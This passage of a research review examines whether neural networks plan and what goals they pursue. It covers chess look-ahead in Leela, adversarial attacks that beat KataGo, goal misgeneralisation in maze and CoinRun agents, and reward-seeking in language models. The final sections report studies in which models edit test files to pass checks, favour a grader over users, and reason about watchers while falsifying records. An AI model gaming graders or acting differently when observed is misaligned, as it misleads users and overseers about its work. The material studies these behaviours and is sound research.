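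The critic tested Leela on composed chess problems, which look quite different from positions in normal games. In 1,895 problems with only one winning move, Leela chose that move slightly more than half the time. It solved the longer checkmates more often, although they should have been harder if it was calculating them. Its estimated chance of winning was around 40 percent in the problems it solved, whatever the length of the checkmate, and around 30 percent in those it missed. If it had found the checkmates by calculation, its estimate for the solved problems should have been much higher.

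This is good evidence that Leela often finds the right first move without working out the checkmate, but weaker evidence that it never looks ahead. A member of Jenner's team replied that the problems were probably too hard, so Leela had often picked the right move because it looked natural. The team had tried to exclude such lucky guesses by dropping every puzzle that the smaller network could solve. The same researcher thought that look-ahead might well account for only a small part of Leela's strength, and the critic accepted that Leela might combine a lot of pattern recognition with a little look-ahead.

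*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's own third and fourth. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves. At the seventh move their accuracy was low, though still better than on an untrained network. The head in layer 12 that passes information back from the third move also mattered for the fifth and seventh. Because the network reuses the same mechanism at different distances, the result fits a general procedure better than a store of separate patterns.

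But the mechanism is not very general. The head in layer 12 matters most when the opponent's reply captures the piece that just moved, as in the knight sacrifice. When the reply lands on a different square, no single head has a strong effect.

The limit Cruz found also helps explain the critic's results. Chess players call a checkmate on the seventh move a mate in four, and the composed problems included mates in up to nine. If Leela can look only about seven moves ahead, it must have found the first moves of the longest mates in some other way.

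Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two promising lines. Altering the squares that mattered for one line often made Leela switch to the other. This is closer to search than anything in the original experiments, but a network that recognised two patterns and followed the stronger one would behave the same way.

### Solutions that disappear

Sandmann and colleagues asked whether Leela plays the winning moves it finds. They removed the contributions of the later layers and fed what remained into the policy output to get Leela's top-ranked move after each layer. In a tournament between these cut-down versions, the network was rated 993 after six layers, 1,117 after twelve, 1,670 after fourteen and 2,268 with all its layers.

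In many puzzles, an earlier layer ranked the winning move first but the full network chose another move. Using the same selection criteria as Jenner and colleagues, the researchers found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They included only puzzles where Leela, after the first move was played for it, gave each of its remaining moves in the solution a probability of over 50 percent.

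An early layer with a crude preference for aggressive moves would select some of the solutions by chance, because about 87 percent of them involve a sacrifice and more than three quarters begin with a check. Unless this explanation is ruled out first, it would be misleading to say that Leela had computed the solution and then discarded it.

The researchers therefore repeated the earlier experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The third move's square again had an unusually large effect. A probe could still predict the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. In 62 percent of the forgotten puzzles, cutting the one connection in layer 12 had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095. In one mate-in-two puzzle, cutting that connection lowered the probability of the winning move from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. So look-ahead supported the right move even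 though Leela did not play it.

How much of the support came from look-ahead is less certain. The researchers took puzzles where look-ahead was clearly present and the winning move still ranked first just before the last layer. Cutting the connection knocked the winning move out of first place in 30 percent of these puzzles. In the rest, the move stayed first either because of other look-ahead connections or for simpler reasons.

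The final choice usually changed very late. In 63 percent of forgotten puzzles, the winning move was still on top halfway through the last layer, after its attention heads had done their work. To find out what displaced it, the researchers measured how much each layer favours moves that improve some feature of the position, such as the safety of the player's own king:

Δc = Σ π(m) · Δc(m)

Here π(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m, and Δc(m) is how much the move improves the feature. The feature's scores come from formulas in an old version of Stockfish, a leading chess program. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 20 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 50. A layer that gives them probabilities of 70 and 30 percent scores 14 − 15 = −1. A later layer that gives them 90 and 10 percent scores 18 − 5 = 13, so it is more cautious. Leela's early and middle layers favoured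 attacking moves, and its later layers increasingly favoured a safe king and fewer threats from the opponent.

Sandmann and colleagues then pushed the activations in the opposite direction just before the last layer, so that Leela gave less weight to the opponent's threats. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and its success rate on a general set of 10,000 puzzles rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent.

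This shows that caution can change which move Leela plays, but restoring solutions that Leela had calculated may not account for all of the improvement. With the same push, Leela also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so making Leela bolder will help on puzzles in general. Leela also failed 129 puzzles that it had previously solved, while solving 519 that it had previously failed.

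Leela apparently makes this mistake because it learned caution from positions where caution helps, then applied it to puzzles where it doesn't. The training objective does not seem to be the cause. When the researchers ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move. Training would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution if these positions had come up, but they probably never did.

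In 97 percent of forgotten puzzles, Leela's value output rated the position after the winning move above the position after the move its policy output ranked first. Getting those two ratings takes two extra runs of the network, one for each position, so the information may not have been available when Leela chose its move. Still, a program that tried both moves and compared the ratings would have picked the right one in nearly all of these puzzles.

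### A missed mate in one

A newer Leela network can miss a win that requires looking only one move ahead. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a position where White can checkmate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8 percent, lower than the 35.8 percent it gave a pawn capture. It gave a different queen move 26.1 percent.

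A program that tried every legal move would find the checkmate, so the network does not carry out even a complete one-move search. But it does represent the facts that make the move work. A white bishop supports the queen on h7, and weakening the network's representation of that support reduced the probability of the checkmate to 0.7 percent. When the researchers altered the activations to represent a nearby black rook as defending h7, which it does not, the probability fell to 9.3 percent.

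Oddly, the probability rose to 91.7 percent when Lin and colleagues removed a white pawn from g2, which seems to have nothing to do with the checkmate. Erasing only the network's internal signal for that pawn had almost the same effect. They think the pawn made the network give too much weight to defence, much like the caution in the forgotten puzzles. That is plausible, but the evidence for their detailed explanation is weaker. Changing the intermediate signals that were supposed to link the pawn to the decision moved the probabilities by only two to four percentage points, and the evidence comes from a single position.

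They also measured how much the features behind the network's top two moves overlap. A feature is a pattern of activity that represents something such as "there is an enemy knight here". For each move, they listed the 100 features that most affected its probability. The two lists shared about 13 features on average, but only about 3 when the network was confident. The network therefore appears to assess candidate moves largely separately and in parallel. This resembles how a search compares moves, but a network could assess each move by heuristics just as easily as by its consequences.

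### Chess with the wrong pieces

If a chess network relies heavily on stored patterns, it should play worse in positions unlike those it was trained on. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) tested this in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* by training a network to imitate Stockfish's moves, without using reward. They removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as two white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour.

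When later tested on puzzles of this kind, the network made legal moves 99.6 percent of the time and found the complete solution 54.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.8 percent on familiar puzzles. It played much worse only in extreme cases. On boards with as many as 15 white knights, 90 percent of its moves were still legal, but they matched Stockfish's first choice only 2 percent of the time.

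The network also played whole games of two chess variants. Chess960 shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played against five weakened versions of a search program in each variant, and against people and other programs on Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves | Place among six players | Lichess rating |
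|---|---|---|---|
| Standard chess | 99.9% | 3rd | 1550 |
| Chess960 | 99.4% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 96.0% | 6th | 1178 |

In Chess960, the network fell behind the search programs but kept its rating on Lichess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that its human opponents there also play worse, because they too rely on remembered openings, while a search program works the same way from any starting position.

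The network's knowledge of the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions better than its judgement of which move to play. We would expect this if it relies heavily on stored judgements, though nobody checked its internals for look-ahead. It is also a much weaker player than Leela, so the result may not apply to stronger networks.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

A program with a hand-written search certainly looks ahead, so its failures can show how far planning makes up for bad judgement. The Go program KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. Like Leela's, its network learns to imitate the search in games the program plays against itself. In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it.

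Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program whose only task was to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version beat KataGo, when KataGo played without search, by getting it to end the game too early. After the researchers added a rule that blocked this method, a new version learned a better one. The new version gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then surrounds and captures the group.

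The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs, and training it took about 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo. It still beat the strongest KataGo network of the time, even when KataGo searched far more than usual:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

Searching 4,096 positions per move, KataGo is already much stronger than any human. Searching 10 million can take over an hour per move on good home hardware. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but more search clearly helped without solving the problem.

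The weakness is in how KataGo's network evaluates rings. For most of a game it went on to lose, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent. It often detected the danger only one move before losing the ring, when it was too late.

The search has trouble correcting this mistake because it depends on the same network. Even with only two reasonable choices per turn, there would be about a million ways to play the next 20 moves, and real positions offer many more. The search therefore has to concentrate on moves the network rates highly and rely on the network's estimates wherever it stops. If the network rates the ring as safe, the search will rarely explore the moves that capture it and will rate the resulting positions too highly. Searching more helps mainly by reaching the capture itself, where the mistake becomes obvious.

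This bears on the disagreement between Turner and gwern about what AlphaZero optimises. KataGo's search was built to win games, but in these positions it optimised for high estimates from its network, and those estimates did not predict winning.

People can also carry out the attack, so it does not depend on a computer's precision. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned it by studying the attacking program's games and then won over 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. Other people have since used it against several other Go programs.

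### Three defences that failed

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08 percent, from positions where an attack on a ring was already under way. This stopped the original attacker almost completely. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won 47 percent of games against the improved KataGo, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

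In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a vision transformer, in case the usual type had trouble taking in a whole ring at once. They then trained new attackers against each defence. The table combines their results with a figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

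| Defence | Positions searched per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The May 2024 and December 2023 networks faced different attackers, so the May network's higher loss rate does not mean that KataGo had become weaker. All the attacks in the table use rings, but Tseng and colleagues also found one without a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. This attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but it worked less well when KataGo searched more.

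The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo rarely lost to the attackers it had trained against. One newly trained attacker won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. None of the tests covers KataGo networks released after May 2024, which may be more resistant.

Human players see the rings in the different attacks as much alike and find them equally easy to defend against. KataGo's network seems to have learned to handle particular rings without learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing against itself is part of the cause. An opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it, so training doesn't correct it, which is another case of the exploration problem.

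### Rivals or parts of one decision?

In the forgotten puzzles, planning and heuristics seem to have opposite effects. Look-ahead raises the probability of a sacrifice, but cautious heuristics lower it enough that Leela rejects the move. The last layer, where most of these reversals happen, also raises Leela's rating by about 600 points, so a network without it would play much worse chess even though it would find more sacrifices.

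Sandmann and colleagues also tested Leela with its hand-written search switched back on. With enough search, the program found the winning moves in forgotten puzzles, but it needed more search when the last layer guided it than when the second-to-last layer did. In puzzles that the network had already solved, the last layer reduced the amount of search needed. So the same heuristics can speed up or slow down a search, depending on whether they suit the position.

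KataGo's search could not work without the network's judgements, which determine the lines of play it examines and how it rates them. Planning and heuristics are therefore better described as parts of one decision than as alternatives. They can still favour different moves, and good planning does not guarantee that the planned move will be played.

A blunder is poor evidence that a network cannot plan, because Leela had often computed the line it failed to play. Researchers also cannot predict what a network will do just by finding a planning mechanism in it. To find out whether look-ahead decided a particular move, they have to disable the look-ahead and see whether the move changes.

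The heuristics may also come partly from planning. Leela's policy learned from millions of search results, so when it chooses a cautious move without searching, it may be because search recommended that move in many similar positions.

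## Does behaviour follow a goal when the surroundings change?

If a coin always lies at the right-hand end of a level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that simply runs right will behave the same. Both earn full reward, so the reward does not favour either. Researchers tell them apart by moving the coin and watching what the agent does without further training.

The agent may stop doing anything sensible. It may repeat a routine that only works from a familiar starting point, such as a memorised list of turns. Or it may skilfully reach something other than the coin from wherever it starts. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this last outcome, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. It differs from specification gaming, in which an agent scores well on a flawed reward function,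 as the CoastRunners boat did. In goal misgeneralisation the reward function is correct, and an agent that runs past the coin scores badly on it.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows two of these outcomes in one agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode, and it learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the bot skilfully around obstacles and kept losing points. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information it needed to notice the problem, and it would have stopped following the bot if it had learned to pursue reward.

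Shah and colleagues count behaviour as directed at a goal if it does well at some task, whether or not the network represents that task internally. Their definition therefore covers very simple habits. They gave the language model Gopher ten examples of sums with two unknown numbers, in which it had to ask for each unknown before answering. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking at least one question before answering. Copying the pattern of the examples would produce the same behaviour, so the definition identifies a kind of failure without settling its cause.

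### CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin gives 10 points, and nothing else gives any. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 different levels with the coin always against the wall at the right-hand end, then put the coin in random places.

The agents still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. Training on varied layouts had taught them to move around unfamiliar levels but not what to look for, because the coin's position never varied. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often, and raising that percentage reduced the misses further.

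An agent can fail in this game by losing skill as well as by pursuing a changed goal. In slides on the same work, Langosco and colleagues give the example of an agent that sees the game with altered contrast and loses skill.

The coin had always been beside a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall. To check, the researchers made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right.

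This experiment also gives some evidence that the agent did not choose its moves using the estimate of future reward it learned in training. That estimate comes from the critic, a second output trained by the agent's training method, PPO. It was highest when the agent stood at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to it. If the agent had used this estimate to choose its moves, it would have stayed at the wall or gone back to it.

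### Is "go right" a goal or a habit?

In an earlier account of the experiment from 2021, Koch, Langosco and colleagues called "move right" an "action space proxy". They meant that the agent had replaced the reward with a kind of action and not with something it could see, so "move right" sounds more like a habit than a goal.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and compared the trained agent with a baseline that cannot see the game. The baseline switches at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The table shows how often each agent got a randomly placed coin.

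| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Baseline that only moves right | 55.50% |
| Standard trained agent | 59.13% |
| Agent retrained to seek the coin | 71.70% |

The trained agent's 59 percent is only 3.6 points above the baseline, so most of the coins it collected were simply on its way. Armstrong and colleagues think the gap could come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since an agent that survives longer runs into more coins. In one level, the trained agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it. The retrained agent went back for the coin in the same situation. It had learned from images of the new levels without rewards, plus one human choice between two guesses at what the reward was for.

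Langosco and colleagues had found a slightly different result. Their agents missed the coin less often than an agent that couldn't see it, even when the coin had always been at the end of the level during training. The coin may have attracted them a little, but the two studies used different baselines, so comparing their figures can't show whether it did.

These results don't show whether the agent was trying to reach the right-hand side or merely tended to press "right". It would ignore the coins in either case, so counting the coins it collects can't distinguish the two explanations. A better test would be a level where the only way to the end starts with a long detour to the left. An agent with a habit of moving right would get stuck, while an agent aiming for the end would take the detour. Neither study reports such a test. The agent did have more than one rule, because in another level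 it stopped in front of some monsters and stayed there. Until someone runs the detour test, a habit of moving right combined with good reflexes for obstacles is the simpler explanation.

### How many exceptions training needs

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why a few exceptions in training may not be enough to prevent a network from learning the wrong goal. Suppose a mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner of the maze in 99 levels out of 100. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points per level on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible score could produce that mouse. They prove this for any case where the exceptions are rarer than the shortfall that training tolerates. Going to the corner scores almost as well as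 the best policy, so the mouse need not be stuck at a poor local optimum.

In their experiments, the mouse reliably went for the cheese under ordinary training only when about 10 percent of levels were exceptions. About 1 percent was enough in a second task, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, while a third task, with keys and chests, required about 10 percent. The share needed depends on the task, so CoinRun's 2 percent is not a general rule.

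They also tried training methods that look for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so these methods keep returning to such levels. In the first task, all of them produced a cheese-seeking mouse when only 1 percent of the original levels were exceptions. The methods worked less well when they had to estimate the best possible score from the agent's own past results. With these estimates, one of them did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. When the original levels included no exceptions, only methods that could create them by editing levels could succeed.

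### Moving a target inside the network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside a network that had learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in mazes, always placing the cheese somewhere in a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. Alex Turner, who argued that trained networks do not pursue reward, supervised the project.

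When the cheese was elsewhere, this network usually went to the cheese rather than the corner. Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner divide, and the network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. Three distances predicted which way it would go with 82.4 percent accuracy, and it was more likely to go to the cheese when the cheese was close.

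One of these was the straight-line distance between the cheese and the point where the routes divide, which seemed to matter even when the routes were the same length. A planner's choice should depend only on the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. This suggests that the network tends to move towards cheese that appears nearby. The researchers are less sure of this effect than that of route length, and leaving out straight-line distance lowered the accuracy only to 81.7 percent.

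The researchers then searched the network's activations for the cheese's position. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. In 11 of them, high values marked the position of the cheese. When the researchers replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from a maze where the cheese was somewhere else, the network's preferred move at the dividing point changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes, compared with only 11 percent when the other maze had its cheese in the same place. The channels therefore influence behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's position.

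The researchers could also move the target by editing the network's activations. They removed the cheese and set a single activation, out of 32,768, to a high value. The network then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze. To measure this, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network gave to the moves along the direct path to each square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11.

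These figures are not the chance of reaching the target. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the network would follow the whole path only about 1 percent of the time, or about 3 percent at 0.695. It could still reach the target after some wrong moves, but this measure doesn't count those arrivals.

Putting real cheese on a square attracted the network more strongly than any of the edits did, so other parts of the network, which Mini and colleagues did not find, must also respond to cheese. It was also harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top right corner, which suggests that its tendency to head for that corner still competed with the edits.

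This is much better evidence of an internal goal than anything from CoinRun, because the network represents a place and goes to a different place when the representation changes. It is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban work, in which researchers found and rewrote the network's route. Here, researchers found only the destination and did not establish how the network uses it to choose its next move.

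### A hundred agents with different histories

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether an agent's training history predicts what it will pursue. Their agents saw a small maze as an image. They earned 1 point for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 points for every other step. Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible goals.

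Brown and Young trained 12 agents, one on each goal. They then made copies of each agent and trained every copy on a second goal, one of the eight red or black objects. This added 96 agents, for a total of 108. Each test maze contained two objects. For the tests, Brown and Young added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with each pair, and they recorded which object it reached first, if either.

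Nothing in training determined how an agent should choose between, say, a green ring and a blue plus. Its choices might have been erratic. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the same formula as chess ratings:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

V_A and V_B are the scores of the two objects. If A scores 200 points more than B, the agent should choose A over B about 76 percent of the time. If B also scores 200 points more than C, it should choose A over C about 91 percent of the time. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would not fit any set of scores.

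The researchers calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs, then used them to predict which object the agent would choose more often in each remaining pair. The predictions were correct 89.73 percent of the time. This figure covers a larger group of about 298 agents, including 190 with other training histories, most of which had a second, worthless object in the maze during training. It excludes pairs where the agent chose the two objects almost equally often. Guessing would still be right only half the time, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

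### What the agents preferred

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Crosses had the strongest effect of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest.

An earlier experiment by Langosco and colleagues found the opposite preference, for colour over shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 percent of the time. Agents therefore do not always favour shape over colour, and which feature they pick up depends on the particular images and network.

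Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although neither was rewarded in the second stage. When the two goals shared a feature, the first also limited what the agent learned from the second. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses, and a stronger one for red, than an agent trained only on the red cross. An agent that already heads for red things finds the red cross without learning about crosses. In some of these cases, the agent's score did not drop when the goal changed.

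Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in animals. If a tone already predicts food, an animal learns little about a light that appears with the tone.

### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young turned this into a model that never looks at the network. It gives each colour and shape a value, and the value of an object, v, is the sum of the two. The probability that the agent reaches object A before object B is:

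P(A) = exp(v_A) / (exp(v_A) + exp(v_B) + 1)

The 1 stands for reaching neither. The model simulates training by raising the values of the goal's features, as a policy gradient would, until the goal's total approaches a limit of about 1.4.

The simplest version treats all features alike and starts every value at zero. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond a value of 0.7 each, for a total of 1.4. When training switches to a red cross, the cross object starts at 0.7 because it is red. Training splits the remaining 0.7 equally between its two features, so red rises to 1.05 and cross reaches only 0.35. Without the first stage, cross would have reached 0.7. Diamond stays at 0.7 because no diamond appears in the second stage.

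In the full model, some features can also gain value faster than others. With Brown and Young's fitted parameters, and starting from zero, a red cross gets about two thirds of its value from its shape, while a red diamond gets only 44 percent, which fits the preferences they observed. Training on one feature can also change the value of another in the model, so that training on crosses, for example, makes rings less attractive.

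The researchers compared the full model with simpler ones. The table shows each model's average error, which is how far its predicted probabilities were from the agents' actual choices. For the last column, the researchers fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two.

| Model | Error on all agents | Error when predicting two-stage agents |
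|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 |
| Ignores the order of the goals | 0.153 | 0.202 |
| Uses only the last goal | 0.204 | 0.264 |
| Gives every outcome an equal chance | 0.368 | 0.378 |

An agent's last goal alone is not enough to predict its preferences. Knowing the order of the goals improves the prediction little on average, although it matters when the goals share a feature. The full model uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Giving every agent its own value for every colour and shape would take 2,980 numbers and lower the error only to 0.125.

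The evidence comes from one type of network, one training method and one kind of maze, with one run per training history. Brown and Young hope to extend the approach to language models, which also go through several stages of training, but the goals of language models may not separate into features as neatly as a red cross does.

### Consistent choices without planning

An agent can have consistent preferences without weighing outcomes. If a moth always flies to the brighter of two lamps, and it prefers lamp A to B and B to C, it will also prefer A to C, because brightness puts the lamps in order, and it can do this without predicting what will happen when it arrives.

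Brown and Young's agents could work in the same way. If red and crosses each attract an agent by a certain amount, its choices will fit a single score for each object. Brown and Young's model consists only of such attractions, and it predicts most of what the agents do. An agent that compared the expected results of reaching each object could make the same choices, so the 89.73 percent figure doesn't favour either explanation.

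Other experiments show attraction more directly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, with reward only for the chests. In training, chests were twice as common as keys. When keys were instead twice as common as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys that showed how many it was carrying. An agent that collected keys only to open chests would have no reason to do this. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes was also drawn to useless keys.

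### Tests that could tell them apart

Psychologists face the same problem with animals, and their standard test is to change the value of the outcome. After a rat learns to press a lever for food, the experimenters make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses when no food arrives. The rat should stop if it was pressing because it expected food that it wanted, but continue if it was pressing out of habit. *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), a review of research on decision-making, notes that animals with extensive training often continue.

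*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a version of this test for language-model agents, in which the experimenter either tells the agent that an outcome is now worthless or lets it discover this in a separate phase. Brown and Young's agents are harder to test because they see only the maze, so an experimenter can't tell them that an outcome has lost its value. Researchers could instead train an agent to step away from red crosses right beside it, then place it far from one in a maze. If the agent still walked to the cross and turned away only at the last step, its approach would look like a habit.

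If the agent stopped at once, the result would be harder to interpret. The extra training might have made red crosses less attractive at any distance, in which case even an agent without foresight would stay away. *Predictive representations* (2024) raises a related problem for the animal experiments. An animal could have stored which situations usually follow each action without being able to work out new routes. It would respond correctly when the value of food changed, but not when the same action began to lead somewhere else.

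A stronger test would therefore keep the same objects and change the route to them. If an agent prefers red crosses to blue rings, researchers could put a red cross just behind a wall with no way through and a blue ring at the end of a long open path. An agent guided only by attraction should press up against the wall, while one that works out where its moves lead should go to the ring. The agent would first need some experience of closed-off areas, since every open square in its training mazes was reachable and it might otherwise fail just because the situation was new.

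An agent could still pass by using a rule such as "ignore anything behind a closed wall", so researchers would also need to examine its network. As in the Sokoban studies, they could alter the network's internal signal for a wall, choosing one on the route to the cross and leaving the signals for the objects unchanged. If the agent's internal route changed and it then switched from the ring to the cross, that would be good evidence that it chooses objects by working out whether it can reach them.

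## Do models act on what they believe is rewarded?

Researchers can change a language model's belief about what its grader rewards, which a maze network doesn't have. If the model's behaviour changes with that belief, even against its users' wishes, this is evidence that the model aims at reward.

Ordinary tasks can't show whether a model acts on what it believes is rewarded, because a model that aims to help the user and a model that aims to pass the grader's tests will both write a working program. They behave differently only when the grader rewards something the user doesn't want. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a few training levels corrected most of the agent's mistakes. A similar fix may not work on a model that aims at reward, because it will do whatever the developers reward.

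### What written reasoning can show

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and some of this reasoning mentions reward. Turner pointed out that such remarks don't necessarily express an aim. It is also unclear how closely they are related to what the model does next.

OpenAI examined this in March 2026 using checkpoints of its reasoning model o3 from different stages of capabilities training, before any safety training. In one exercise, the model privately answers a survey, then must give a copy to a safety board. It knows the board will refuse it upgrades if its answers suggest that it seeks power. As training went on, the model wrote more about who might be watching and what might earn reward, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. It also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever was judging it from outside the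 exercise, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading.

A drop in such reasoning is just as hard to interpret. In an exercise about falsifying records, the late copy reasoned about oversight or feedback in 55 percent of runs and misbehaved in 95 percent. The released o3, which had also had safety training, reasoned this way in 3 percent of runs and misbehaved in less than 1 percent. OpenAI could not yet say whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

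### Opposite beliefs for two copies

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure reward-seeking by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. This avoids relying on what the model writes.

The simplest experiments use matters of taste in programming. For example, a Python programmer can build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with a longer loop. Both work, so a model has no strong reason to prefer one unless it is trying to please someone.

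The researchers first had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. Some state that OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to comprehensions, and others that users prefer loops. They then trained one copy of the model under study on these documents. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Finally, both copies did the same programming tasks, with nothing in the prompt about anyone's preferences. The measure is:

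gap = R(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − R(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions)

R is the share of answers that use comprehensions. If the first copy uses them in 80 percent of answers and the second in 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both preferences would have a gap of zero, and one that followed the users' preference would have a negative gap.

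For many comparisons, the researchers convert each share to log-odds before subtracting, because a share close to 0 or 100 percent has little room to move. In these units, a rise from 50 to 60 percent is 0.41 and a rise from 98 to 99 percent is 0.70.

The two preferences conflict so that the model can't satisfy both. Without the opposing preference, a belief about the grader would prove little, because a helpful model might reason that if graders reward comprehensions, users probably like them too. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It read that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions.

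The documents also describe only what people and graders prefer, never how AI systems behave, since a model might copy behaviour it had read about. This is a real risk, because when Anthropic trained models on documents for or against reward hacking, most of the change in how often they cheated came within the first 64 training steps.

### Checking the method on known aims

To check whether the gap measures what it should, the researchers applied the method to models whose aims they had chosen. They trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. The training examples involved conflicts other than the coding styles they tested later.

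On short Python tasks, the gaps favoured the right party for all three versions. With the grader set against users, the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had, so the method detected the direction of the change. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, attributes the remaining lean to weak training. That is plausible, but the method could also be biased towards the grader. How the gap changes from one version of a model to another is therefore better evidence than the size of the gap in a single version.

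Redwood Research provided an independent check. It had used reinforcement learning to train another version of gpt-oss-120b on programming tasks, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and the model had learned to edit the test files. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions across three opponents (users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional law) was 33 points for the original model and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat.

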